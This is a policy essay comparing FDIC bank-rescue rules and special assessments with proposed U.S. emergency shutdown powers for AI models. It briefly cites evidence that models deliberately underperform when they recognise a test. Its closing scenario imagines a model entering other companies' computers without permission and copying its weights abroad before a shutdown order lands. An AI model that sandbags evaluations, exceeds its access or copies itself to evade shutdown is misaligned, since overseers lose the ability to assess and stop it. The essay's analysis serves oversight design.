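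The advantage might return in another crisis. When the auditors modeled the later years with credit risk as high as in the crisis, they estimated that large groups might still have borrowed more cheaply. This is to be expected, because the prospect of a rescue is worth little when failure is unlikely. In the example above, the likely rescue saves depositors 0.16 percent a year if the bank has a 2 percent chance of failing, but only 0.008 percent if the chance is 0.1 percent.

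Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, tried to estimate what lenders believed about bailouts by fitting a model of bank value to the accounts and market prices of six of the largest American banks. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), prices before the crisis implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would not bail out such a bank if it became insolvent. The implied chance rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20 percent.

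Creditors lose money only when no bailout comes, so an increase in the chance of no bailout from 5 to 13 percent multiplies their expected loss by 2.6, even though the chance of a bailout in the model is still about 87 percent on average. Berndt and her co-authors found that, after allowing for changes in the risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt, which is money borrowed from professional investors.

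Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. The extra interest that large American banks pay on unsecured debt rose by 0.34 percentage points after 2010, and Falasconi attributes 0.28 points of that to weaker expectations of a bailout. Both estimates depend heavily on their models, because nobody can observe lenders' beliefs directly. Both indicate that moral hazard at the largest banks has shrunk, though Berndt's figures suggest that a lot of it remains.

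The orderly liquidation authority seems to be part of the reason. Credit rating agencies and large investors told GAO that it was a key influence on their views, and two of the three main agencies had reduced or removed the government support they assumed in some banks' ratings. A written procedure can therefore change behaviour before anyone uses it, if people believe that officials would use it.

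### What depositors did after March 2023

The rescue of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature could have persuaded large depositors that their money was safe at any bank. Law professor Saule Omarova said in American Banker's *Regulators opened can of worms with Silicon Valley-Signature rescues* that officials had in effect guaranteed all wholesale deposits.

Many large depositors did not act as if they had such a guarantee. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used payments between banks to identify 22 that suffered runs in March 2023, mostly because of large institutional depositors. Money also moved to the biggest banks. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende (2024), in *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023*, found in confidential Federal Reserve data that deposits at banks with at least $250 billion of assets grew about 3 percentage points faster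 than at small banks during the week of the March failures, though the large banks had not offered higher interest. Uninsured deposits at the most systemically important banks stayed higher, relative to other large banks, until at least June.

Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank* reports on an FDIC study that found some customers kept withdrawing money from two of the failed banks even after the agency had guaranteed all deposits. Fully insured retail customers, by contrast, had generally not run before the failures.

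The rescue did not make depositors careless, but their caution disciplined banks poorly. Caglio and her co-authors found that the weaknesses associated with the failures could not fully explain why deposits moved to large banks. They concluded that stricter supervision of large banks and a belief that those banks were too big to fail had contributed. Depositors who choose a bank because they are sure the government would save it are still relying on a rescue.

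That choice looked sensible in October 2024, when the First National Bank of Lindsay, a small Oklahoma bank, failed. *Small Banks, Smaller Safety Nets* (Ashar, 2025) reports that officials did not use the systemic risk exception and that uninsured depositors could at first access only half of their money. But moral hazard can also arise without the exception. The legal scholar Ohlrogge suggests that the FDIC has taken to rescuing uninsured depositors whenever it can, without asking for it.

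Professional investors had not watched banks closely before the rescue either. *Pricing Tail Risks* (Seay and Kimble, 2025) examined 297 listed banks and found that share prices reflected heavy reliance on uninsured deposits and, separately, thin capital after unrealised losses. Prices did not reflect the danger of having both, although the data were public. *Reading the Panic* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) found that stock investors noticed bank risk only after the run, and at fewer than a third of listed banks. Shareholders had no guarantee to make them complacent, so moral hazard cannot fully explain the weak monitoring.

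### Whether protected banks take more risk

The evidence on whether deposit insurance makes banks take more risk is mixed. *Depositor discipline and the banking panic of 2023* reports that the vast majority of studies conclude that deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to monitor banks, and that research consistently links it to more risk-taking. But Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reports a study covering 1994 to 2015 in which banks that depended more on insured deposits generally took less risk, or about the same amount. Banks with more than $100 billion of assets also had less debt relative to their capital, though they held many more derivatives. These findings are associations, and strict supervision could partly explain the result for large banks.

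*The Economics of Network-Based Deposit Insurance* (Kim, Kundu and Purnanandam, 2025) isolates the effect better. It studies a network of banks that splits a large deposit into pieces below $250,000 and spreads them among its members, so the customer gets full insurance. Within two weeks of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, these deposits rose by 41 percent to more than $222 billion. The paper compares banks that joined the network around the time of a 2018 rule change with banks that stayed out.

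The member banks gained deposits during the crisis and then took more risk. Compared with the other banks, the mismatch between the maturities of their assets and liabilities widened by 8.3 percentage points, and the share of their commercial property loans that were seriously overdue rose by 0.46 points. This is fairly strong evidence that insurance encourages risk-taking, though it does not show whether the extra risk was excessive.

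### The harm from refusing a rescue

Most bank failures need no rescue. Brookings' *Three cheers for normal bank failure* counts 54 since 2014, and officials used the systemic risk exception for only two of them. But when a failure threatens other banks, refusing a rescue can cause sound banks to fail too. In *Optimal Deposit Insurance In A Macroeconomic Model With Runs* (2025), the risk of bank failure first falls and then rises as deposit insurance increases, because too little insurance encourages runs and too much weakens banks' risk management. In the model, the best level of coverage for the United States in 2008 was close to the actual one.

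Defenders of the 2023 rescue can add that it left losses with the people who chose the risks. Depositors were never very good at judging banks, so on this view wiping out owners and dismissing managers preserves most of the market discipline.

How well punishing a bank's owners deters excessive risk depends on how much capital they have at stake. Suppose a bank can take a bet that is equally likely to gain $2 billion or lose $3 billion, for an average loss of $500 million. If the bank has only $1 billion of capital, its owners can lose no more than that, so they stand to gain $500 million on average and have a reason to take the bet. With $4 billion of capital, they would bear the whole loss and should refuse. Punishing owners therefore works well when a bank has enough capital to cover its losses, but someone else has to prevent such bets when it doesn't.

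### Why a shutdown order is different

A guarantee encourages a bank to take risks by making deposits cheaper to attract. An emergency order that shuts down an AI model has the opposite direct effect on its developer, who loses revenue. If a model earns $10 million a day, a 45-day suspension would cost the developer $450 million. Better safeguards that cut the yearly chance of such an order from 4 percent to 1 percent would then save the developer an expected $13.5 million a year.

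Some moral hazard remains, because an early shutdown also limits the damage for which victims could sue. A developer might spend less on its own monitoring if it expects officials to catch what it misses. It might also treat officials' silence as approval after they test a model. Relying on officials in these ways would be unwise, since they may be unable to reach every copy of a model.

In August 2024 guidance described by GAO, bank regulators told certain large banks not to assume use of the systemic risk exception in their plans for the FDIC to wind them up. An AI law could address moral hazard in a similar way by barring developers from counting a government order as one of their safeguards.

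### Hiding incidents

The penalty that makes developers careful also gives them a reason to hide what goes wrong. Suppose the same developer discovers that its model has broken into another company's network. If it reports the break-in, it faces a 50 percent chance of the $450 million suspension, an expected cost of $225 million. If it says nothing, it faces a 30 percent chance that officials find out and suspend the model anyway, an expected cost of $135 million.

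A fine for concealment would have to exceed $300 million for honesty to cost the company less than concealment. If officials had a better than even chance of discovering the concealment, honesty would cost less even without a fine. Evaluators inside the company with a duty to report could therefore deter concealment more than a large fine would. Signature's managers gave examiners inaccurate reports, which suggests that the temptation to conceal is real.

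OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but neither House bill was in force, so the disclosure could not be grounds for an order under either one. To encourage reporting, Congress could promise that a developer who reports promptly will face only the narrowest order that would contain the danger. It should not promise immunity, because a developer could then keep a dangerous model running by reporting the danger.

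### Customers who expect no interruption

An AI developer's customers are in much the same position as uninsured depositors. Suppose a hospital would lose $5 million if officials suspended the model it uses, and there is a 1 percent chance of that each year. Its expected loss is $50,000 a year, so a backup system costing $30,000 a year is worth buying. If the hospital thinks officials are 80 percent likely to exempt hospitals, its expected loss falls to $10,000 a year and it will do without the backup.

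If thousands of customers count on officials not to shut down a model, a shutdown becomes so harmful that officials hesitate to order one, which proves the customers right. Customers may also prefer the largest developer because officials would be least willing to shut down its models, much as depositors moved to the largest banks in 2023.

The June 2026 export order against Anthropic gave customers reason to doubt that they would always have access. The FRONTIER Act would allow narrower orders that spare hospitals, which would protect patients but give hospitals less reason to keep a backup. Congress could resolve this by requiring hospitals and utilities to keep a fallback and test it regularly, even if they expect an exemption.

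### Officials who wait

Officials, too, can take risks whose consequences fall on other people. The harm from a shutdown is immediate and visible, while the harm from waiting may never happen or may come under a successor. Bank regulators who waited in the 1980s often increased the eventual losses.

Officials could also act too soon, a danger that the Congressional Research Service describes in banking as having "itchy trigger fingers". An order to suspend an AI model might cost the government very little, since the developer and its customers would bear most of the loss. Officials may therefore be too quick to suspend a small developer's model and too slow to suspend one that half the country's hospitals use. Tested backups would give them less reason to delay in the second case, because they would know that hospitals could manage without the model for a few weeks.

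## Who pays afterwards

Officials who make emergency decisions rarely pay the costs, and for bank rescues Congress has decided in advance who does. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the FDIC must recover any loss from using the systemic risk exception through special assessments, charged to banks after the event. It can also charge banks' parent companies if the Treasury secretary agrees.

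Until 2009 the FDIC had little choice about how to recover the loss from a rescue. The earlier wording of the statute, preserved in CustomsMobile's notes, required the agency to recover it "expeditiously" from all insured banks, by applying one rate to a fixed formula. A small rural bank would have had to help pay for a rescue on the scale of Citigroup's. Jones Day's *The Helping Families Save Their Homes Act of 2009* (2009) describes the housing law, signed on May 20, 2009, that also replaced this formula. The FDIC must now consider which kinds of institution benefited from the rescue, the state of the economy and the effect on the industry. It can exempt some banks and spread the payments over several years, but it still has to recover the whole loss.

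### The bill for March 2023

The FDIC first had to decide how much of its loss came from protecting uninsured depositors. Its final rule, in the Federal Register (2023), multiplied the total loss at each bank by the uninsured share of its deposits:

| | Estimated total loss | Uninsured share | Loss to recover by special assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $17.8 billion | 88% | $15.7 billion |
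| Signature Bank | $0.9 billion | 67% | $0.6 billion |
| **Both** | **$18.7 billion** | | **$16.3 billion** |

The other $2.4 billion stayed with the insurance fund, which banks finance through regular premiums.

This method only approximates what the exception cost. In the earlier example of a bank with $6 billion of insured and $4 billion of uninsured deposits, selling the whole bank cost the fund $1.7 billion. The FDIC's method would charge 40 percent of that, or $680 million, to the industry, although the sale cost only $500 million more than liquidation. But the true difference depends on what a liquidation would have raised, which nobody can observe after a rescue.

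The FDIC charged each banking group on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion, as reported for December 31, 2022. The rate was 3.36 basis points (0.0336 percent) a quarter for eight quarters. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits therefore paid on $100 billion, or $33.6 million a quarter, which would have totaled $268.8 million over two years. A bank with $6 billion paid $336,000 a quarter.

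Because the date was in the past, no bank could reduce its bill by moving deposits after the rescue. But a bank that lost deposits in the March panic still paid on what it had held in December.

The $5 billion deduction spared nearly all of the country's roughly 4,400 insured banks. The FDIC identified 114 banking groups that had to pay, and mergers had reduced the number to 110 by September 2025. According to Reorg, the 48 groups with more than $50 billion of assets would pay 95 percent of the total.

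The bill kept changing as the FDIC sold the failed banks' assets. The agency estimated the loss to be recovered at $15.8 billion in May 2023, $16.3 billion that November and $16.7 billion in September 2025. At one stage it expected to need two extra quarters of payments. By late 2025 it was on course to collect about $250 million too much, so it cut the rate for the eighth quarter to 2.97 basis points (FDIC, *Special Assessment Collection*, 2025). The bank in the example owed $29.7 million for that quarter and $264.9 million in all.

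A lawsuit may reduce the bill further. The FDIC had counted as a loss the $1.71 billion that Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company was claiming from it. *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors* (Williams, 2026) reports that a federal judge let the agency keep the money on August 28, 2026, finding that the parent's managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety. If the ruling survives any appeal and the FDIC turns out to have collected too much, the agency will credit the surplus against the regular premiums of the banks that paid. With no other change in the estimates, the bank in the example would receive a credit of about $27 million. About a tenth of the bill would then shift from the failed bank's competitors to its former parent's creditors.

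The FDIC will make one more correction when it closes the two receiverships. It will give banks another credit if they have paid too much, or impose a final charge with 45 days' notice if they have paid too little.

The FDIC could use this slow, self-correcting process only because it already had a fund to spend from. Banks made their first payment in June 2024, more than 15 months after the rescue, and their last scheduled payment in March 2026.

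### Other ways to divide the cost

The FDIC charged fees for the industry-wide guarantees of October 2008 while the guarantees were in force, before anyone knew what they would cost. According to the FDIC's *2009 Annual Report*, banks at first paid a surcharge of 10 basis points a year, or $1 million per $1 billion, on the part of each covered account that ordinary insurance did not protect. The FDIC would have covered any shortfall with a special assessment.

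A fee is fairer than a later charge in one respect, because a bank that does not want the guarantee can leave and pay nothing. But officials have to guess the right fee, and they set the one for the account guarantee far too low. Fees from the separate debt guarantee covered the gap, so banks that had issued debt under it paid for failures among banks that had used the account guarantee for their customers' payroll accounts.

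The orderly liquidation authority makes a failed firm's creditors pay before its competitors do. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to wind the firm up, and repays the loan first from the firm's own assets. If those will not cover the loan within five years, the FDIC must take back money from creditors who received more than they would have in an ordinary liquidation, with some exceptions. If that is still not enough, it charges other large financial companies, generally those with at least $50 billion of assets. For example, if the FDIC borrowed $20 billion, recovered $17 billion from the firm's assets and took back $1 billion from creditors, the large companies would owe the remaining $2 billion. Dodd-Frank forbids any loss to taxpayers, but nobody knows how well this order of payment would work in a crisis.

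### Whether the survivors should pay

Any charge on surviving firms makes careful firms pay for the mistakes of careless ones. A well-run bank had no control over Silicon Valley Bank's bond purchases and no vote on the rescue. Reorg reports that some large banks, including Wells Fargo, opposed the 2023 assessment.

In reply, the FDIC (2023) argued that the banks it charged had gained the most from the rescue, because large and regional banks with many uninsured deposits were the most exposed to runs. This is convincing for regional banks, several of which were struggling to meet withdrawals that weekend. It is less obviously true of the very largest banks, which were attracting deposits from frightened customers of smaller ones. They would still have suffered in a wider crisis, but nobody can say how much, since GAO could not measure the guarantee's effect.

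Custody banks, which hold securities on behalf of investors, asked to pay less, and other banks asked the FDIC to exclude deposits backed by collateral. Bankregblog's *FDIC Finalizes Special Assessment* reports that the agency refused, reasoning that banks with large uninsured deposits had benefited whatever they did with the money and that collateral does not fully prevent runs. As a result, two banks with equal uninsured deposits paid the same, even if one had kept the money in much safer assets.

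Most of the 312 comment letters on the proposal supported it, but that is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because the deduction had exempted most banks. The better defence is that the alternatives were worse. The failed banks' shareholders had already lost their investment, so the remaining options were to charge taxpayers or thousands of small banks that had few uninsured deposits.

### The costs of an AI emergency order

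If a model were suspended by order, the government would have to spend money investigating, finding any copies and helping victims restore their systems. Customers would lose a service they relied on, and the developer would lose revenue. The developer's loss would be hard to justify if officials were wrong about the danger.

The June 2026 export order gave a mild example of the last two. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption. Many customers could fall back on older Claude models, which stayed available. DW described the order as a potentially major setback to the company's plans to sell shares to the public. On June 30, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the government had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day.

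Neither U.S. House bill provides for an industry levy, insurance or public compensation. The House text of the FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only to fund a public register. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to warn its users about an order, but would not give them any right to payment. Taxpayers, customers and the developer would each bear whatever costs fell on them.

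The FRONTIER Act would even remove one possible source of compensation. A licensed verifier that missed a catastrophic danger would be immune from almost all lawsuits over the resulting harm. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost millions of dollars because of a careless assessment could recover nothing from the verifier.

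The three ways of paying suit different costs:

| | Industry levy | Insurance | Public compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Good, after the responsible developer has paid what it can | Could help that developer pay | Useful as an advance |
| Lost service to users | Poor | Good for small disruptions, poor for large ones | Poor, except for essential services |
| Losses of a developer wrongly stopped | Poor | Hard to price | Good |

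The developer responsible for an AI emergency should be the first to pay for the response. Unlike a failed bank, it may have plenty of money. Federal law on oil spills takes a similar approach. A fund financed largely by a tax on oil pays for the clean-up at once, and the government then tries to recover the cost from the polluter. A fund like this for AI would let investigators start on the first day. If the responsible company could not pay, a levy on other developers could refill the fund.

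The FDIC's formula would be easy to adapt. Suppose $200 million of response costs remained unpaid, and Congress charged each developer on its AI spending above $1 billion over the previous three years. If that spending totalled $400 billion across all developers, a rate of 0.05 percent would raise the money. A developer that had spent $41 billion would pay $20 million. The argument that surviving firms benefit from calm would partly apply, since a quick response to one dangerous model might keep customers from abandoning the others.

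Insurance can cover lost service when an order affects few customers. The hospital in the earlier example, which stood to lose $5 million, should expect to pay at least $50,000 a year in premiums, which is its expected yearly loss. But an insurer that covered 2,000 such hospitals would collect $100 million a year and owe $10 billion, or a century of premiums, if one order suspended a model they all used. Ordinary business policies may not help either, because many cover income lost to a government order only if there was physical damage nearby. Many firms discovered this when pandemic orders closed them in 2020.

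Compensating customers from a levy or public funds would spread the loss more widely, but it would also reward those who had not bought a backup. Congress could make a narrow exception by treating the cost of keeping patients safe or water running as part of the emergency response.

If officials wrongly stop a developer, the government is the natural payer. A levy would be perverse because it would make the developer's rivals pay for the officials' mistake. Private insurers would struggle to set a price because the risk depends on how future officials will use a power that nobody has used yet. However, under general administrative law, a court that strikes down an order usually cannot award damages. The developer could claim that the government had taken its property, but the AIG shareholders' case shows how slow and uncertain a claim for money against the government can be.

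"Wrongly" also needs a definition. If the government owed money whenever a danger turned out to be smaller than officials had feared, officials would hesitate in the uncertain cases that emergency powers exist for. A better test is whether they had enough evidence when they acted. The FRONTIER Act's hearings already use an "adequate evidence" test. Congress could add that if the Secretary fails it, the government must compensate the developer from the day the order took effect.

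The payment should cover lost profit, not lost revenue. If the developer in the earlier example saved $4 million a day in running costs while its model was offline, the 45-day suspension would cost it $270 million rather than the $450 million it lost in revenue.

Under this test, a developer would bear the cost of a reasonable mistake by the government. That is harsh, but easier to defend than making the public insure every AI company against false alarms. A court should apply the test instead of the department, even if it rules months after the model is back online. Under the bill, the Secretary decides the outcome of the hearing, and has a strong reason not to find an error if the government would then owe $270 million.

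## Where AI developers differ from banks

Congress could easily adapt the FDIC's levy formula to AI developers. But other parts of the financial model depend on facts about banks that are not true of AI, so a law that copied them unchanged could be unfair to developers or too slow to stop a dangerous AI model.

### Money and shutdown orders

Bank rescues mostly give money to people who want it, so a bank that needs an emergency loan will disclose its finances to get one. A shutdown order takes away a developer's product, so the developer has reason to dispute the evidence and perhaps to withhold it.

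An AI law needs safeguards that the systemic risk exception lacks, such as an early hearing and a rule for ending an emergency order. Officials also need a legal right to see the developer's records, since they cannot count on the developer to cooperate.

Bank regulators do have one power that resembles a shutdown order. They can close a bank against its owners' wishes, and they can rely on a number set by law when they do. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent or less of its total assets, the regulator must generally appoint a receiver within 90 days. Tangible equity is what the owners would have left after the bank paid its debts, not counting assets such as goodwill.

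### No agreed measure of danger

No test of an AI model has the same standing as that ratio. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined a framework for federal AI law that OpenAI published in June and found no agreed way to measure loss of control, recursive self-improvement, or a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Congress could leave the definitions to regulators, but that can take a long time. Khan points out that a 2022 law requires companies to report serious cyber incidents, but the term still had no settled definition four years later.

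Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to supply the missing numbers by adapting Basel III, the international bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The main measure estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. Autonomy measures how freely the model can act, relative to the most autonomous system seen so far. Reach measures how many users and systems it could affect, relative to the most widely used model. A higher result would bring stricter controls, such as more audits or isolation from networks.

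Suppose a model took 10²⁷ operations to train. An evaluator who scores its autonomy at 0.5 and its reach at 0.2 gets a result of 10²⁶, while another who chooses 0.8 and 0.5 gets 4 × 10²⁶. Mehta points out that banks' risk-weighted assets are also estimates and have still proved useful. But accountants have shared rules for valuing a loan, and nobody has yet calibrated these scores in practice. Mehta also cites evidence that some models deliberately do worse on a test when they recognise it as one, whereas a loan's value does not change when an examiner inspects it.

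An agreed measure can fail as an early warning, as capital ratios did before the 2023 bank runs, but it works well for settling whether officials may act. Until AI has a similar measure, an emergency trigger should rest mainly on events that people can verify, such as a model entering a computer without permission. Capability scores are more useful for deciding which developers to watch closely.

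### Weekends, copies and borders

The weekend gave bank officials a helpful pause in March 2023, but AI models keep running through weekends. An AI law therefore has to authorize officials to order a pause, and those officials must be on call at night.

Announcing a guarantee can be enough to end a bank run. Once depositors believe that the government will pay, they have no reason to withdraw, and the government may never have to pay anything. Citigroup's shares jumped after officials announced its 2008 rescue, weeks before they signed a determination.

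An order to stop a model takes effect only when someone stops every machine running it. Officials also cannot recall copies of the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, once other people have them. Early news of an order might even prompt people to download the model while they still can. Khan adds that developers who publish a model's weights can no longer observe incidents involving it, so a duty to report incidents does not work for such models. Officials therefore gain most by acting before a model spreads. After that, they need powers over whoever owns the machines, such as cloud providers.

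National borders make an AI emergency harder to manage than a bank failure. An American bank has a charter from a federal or state regulator, and when it fails, the FDIC takes control of its offices and records. An AI developer needs no charter, and its model may run on servers in Ireland or have been built by a Chinese company. An American order could keep a foreign model from American customers but could not stop it from running abroad.

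Bank regulators have dealt with a milder form of this problem through the Basel Committee, which sets common standards that each country's regulators apply. Mehta wants AI agencies to do the same, with a shared format for reports and agreements to recognise each other's work. These measures would help agencies warn one another, but they would not let an American official switch off a computer in another country.

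### Who wants to copy financial regulation

Several people want AI regulation to borrow from finance, mostly from its routine supervision rather than its crisis determinations. Mehta would designate "systemically important AI institutions", whose failure or compromise could harm the whole sector, and hold them to stricter rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also suggests obligations that grow with a company's importance. It cites the rules for the largest global banks, which regulators sort into five groups with rising capital requirements. Regulators keep the top group empty to deter banks from growing into it.

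Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision like a bank's. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and, if they found a serious risk, delay a release. Wills argues that this suits a fast-changing industry because supervisors can start with informal guidance and learn as they go, whereas detailed rules soon go out of date. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* makes a similar case, but treats an office inside the company as optional and emphasizes access to information and sustained attention to each company.

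In 2026 the proposal with the most powerful backers was for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokers and regulates them under the SEC's supervision. A Lawfare contributor proposed the idea in April. According to Lawfare, Google adopted it in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed a version in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing.

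Under Google's version, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls such a body a reasonable answer that leaves much undefined. The body could collect good evidence for an emergency decision, but if AI companies paid for it, it should not vote on whether to shut one of them down.

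Wills concedes that supervisors of AI developers might defer to an industry that pays far better than the government, or use their discretion arbitrarily, and that hackers might target the secrets supervisors hold. Khan questions the need for private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government could test their models itself, perhaps sooner and more independently. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026) questions bank supervision itself after the 2023 bank failures, which included the second, third and fourth largest in American history.

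That question is reasonable because Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were slow to respond. An AI law should give examiners the same kind of access but less freedom to wait.

### Whether to create the power in advance

Some critics object to any new emergency power, however well Congress designs it. Two other pieces by people writing for the Cato Institute support Frazier's warning that emergency powers could become routine. Many such powers have become "near-blank checks" for the executive, according to the abstract of a Cato handbook chapter posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits, and that this endangers protected speech.

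The fullest version of the debate is about emergency powers in general, not AI. The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defended using emergency powers, in some cases, to make lasting changes that a deadlocked legislature could not. Schmidt and Kimbrell replied in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, written for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group that campaigns to limit emergency powers.

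In their response, *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos stress that their test is strict. An emergency measure that transforms policy must have broad support across party lines, have a time limit, and be open to court review. It also must not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. Donald Trump's border wall and Joe Biden's student debt relief both fail this test. Of the American cases they examined, only George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes, which the president-elect and the Democratic leaders of Congress supported. They argue that governments will use emergencies to change policy anyway, so courts need a way to separate abuses from legitimate cases.

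Schmidt and Kimbrell call consensus in a crisis a mirage, because frightened people support measures they would normally resist and opponents keep quiet for fear of looking disloyal. They also dispute the car industry example, because the Senate had voted down a rescue and Bush used a fund that Congress had created for financial institutions. They think the proper evidence of consensus is a law. Chachko and Linos answer that their protection for vulnerable groups guards against a consensus driven by fear, and that time limits stop it from becoming permanent.

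Schmidt and Kimbrell are more convincing about the car rescue, since it is hard to find consensus for something the Senate had just rejected. Their argument is weaker against an AI emergency law, which Congress would have passed. A short suspension of one model is meant to restore normal conditions, so it does not need the special justification that Chachko and Linos offer for lasting change. Their test would be more useful for an order halting a whole class of models. Their concern for vulnerable groups could matter even for a single model, for example if deaf people relied on it for live captions.

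Frazier's remaining fear is that officials would use the power too readily. In *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, Schmidt supports a bill that would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill cleared committees in December 2024 with only one vote against, but had not returned in the next Congress when Schmidt wrote. An AI law could let officials renew a suspension once and require a vote of Congress for anything longer. This would stop one official from keeping a model offline indefinitely, though it would not prevent a hasty first order.

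### A Saturday night under three procedures

Suppose that at 10 p.m. on a Saturday, an evaluator at an AI company reports that a widely used commercial model has entered computers at 12 other companies, apparently without permission. Nobody has died. Both House bills cover the company and the model. Officials cannot tell whether the fault affects one customer's copy or every copy, so any order will stop the model for everyone.

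A procedure copied from the FDIC's exception might require two boards, one of AI testers and one of cybersecurity officials, to each recommend an order by a two-thirds vote. The Commerce Secretary would then consult the president and decide whether leaving the model running would seriously harm public safety, and whether an order would reduce the harm. In this hypothetical case, the evaluator phones officials at once, staff need a day to collect and write up the evidence, the formal steps then take four and a half hours (as in March 2023), and the company obeys any order immediately.

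| Time | What officials know | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Three bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 10 p.m. | The evaluator's report, based on the company's logs | No sign yet of harm on the required scale | Homeland Security starts consulting | Staff start collecting evidence |
| Sunday, 2 a.m. | Engineers confirm that the logs are genuine | Still no order | **Shutdown order** | Staff are drafting |
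| Sunday, 9 a.m. | One of the 12 companies controls a city's water treatment | The Secretary considers an order | Order in force | Staff are drafting |
| Sunday, 10 a.m. | No change | **Provisional order** | Order in force | Staff are drafting |
| Sunday, 10 p.m. | A full written case | Order in force | Order in force | The boards start to meet |
| Monday, 2:30 a.m. | No change | Order in force | Order in force | **Shutdown order** |

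Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary can act before any deaths or damage occur. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines loss of control to include a model disobeying its developer in a "high-stakes context". The company might argue that the bill covers only unintended goals, and that its model was still pursuing the user's goal, though by means nobody intended. That argument would probably not stop an emergency order, but it might succeed in court later.

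The Commerce Secretary has to wait until the link to the water supply suggests that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the same gap in the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. If the company was big enough, the Under Secretary could at least demand an immediate assessment on Saturday night.

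If the report is right, the model breaks into two more companies every hour and copies its weights to a server abroad at noon on Sunday. If the report is wrong, a cybersecurity firm reveals the mistake at 3 p.m. on Sunday by producing contracts which show that all 12 companies had hired it to test their defences. The firm had used the model to run the tests.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Three bodies |
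|---|---|---|---|
| Report right: companies entered before the order | 36 | 20 | 69 |
| Report right: order comes before the model copies itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report wrong: time offline when the mistake comes to light | 5 hours | 13 hours | None |

The three-body procedure handles the false alarm best because the contracts arrive before anyone votes. It handles a real alarm worst, and by a wider margin than you would expect from the number of companies, because the order on Monday stops the original model but not the copy abroad.

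The law has to deal with officials who will not admit a mistake, as well as sensible ones who would lift a mistaken order on Sunday afternoon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could wait 14 days for an answer to its request to lift the order. If it also asked for a hearing on Sunday, a provisional order would lapse within 37 days unless the Secretary had issued a final one. At $10 million a day, those 37 days could cost the company $370 million before a court considered the evidence.

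Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have until Friday to answer a request made on Sunday afternoon, and the order has no end date. The company could go straight to the appeals court, but it might wait weeks for a ruling on whether to pause the order. If the contracts surfaced on Tuesday, an order from the three bodies could be just as hard to lift, because the FDIC's exception has no appeal procedure to copy.

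Letting one official suspend a model for 72 hours would improve the three-body procedure considerably. If that official stopped the model at 2 a.m. on Sunday, a real attack would end after reaching 20 companies, before the model had copied itself. The boards would have until 2 a.m. on Wednesday to decide what to do next. In a false alarm, the company's model would be offline for 13 hours if officials were reasonable, and for three days if they were not.

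All of these times depend on a phone call that the evaluator has no legal duty to make. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident through a confidential channel, but it would require officials to review only the reports from developers. The developer would have 72 hours to report the incident under the FRONTIER Act and 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act. At two companies an hour, the model could enter another 144 companies before the first deadline and 720 before the second.
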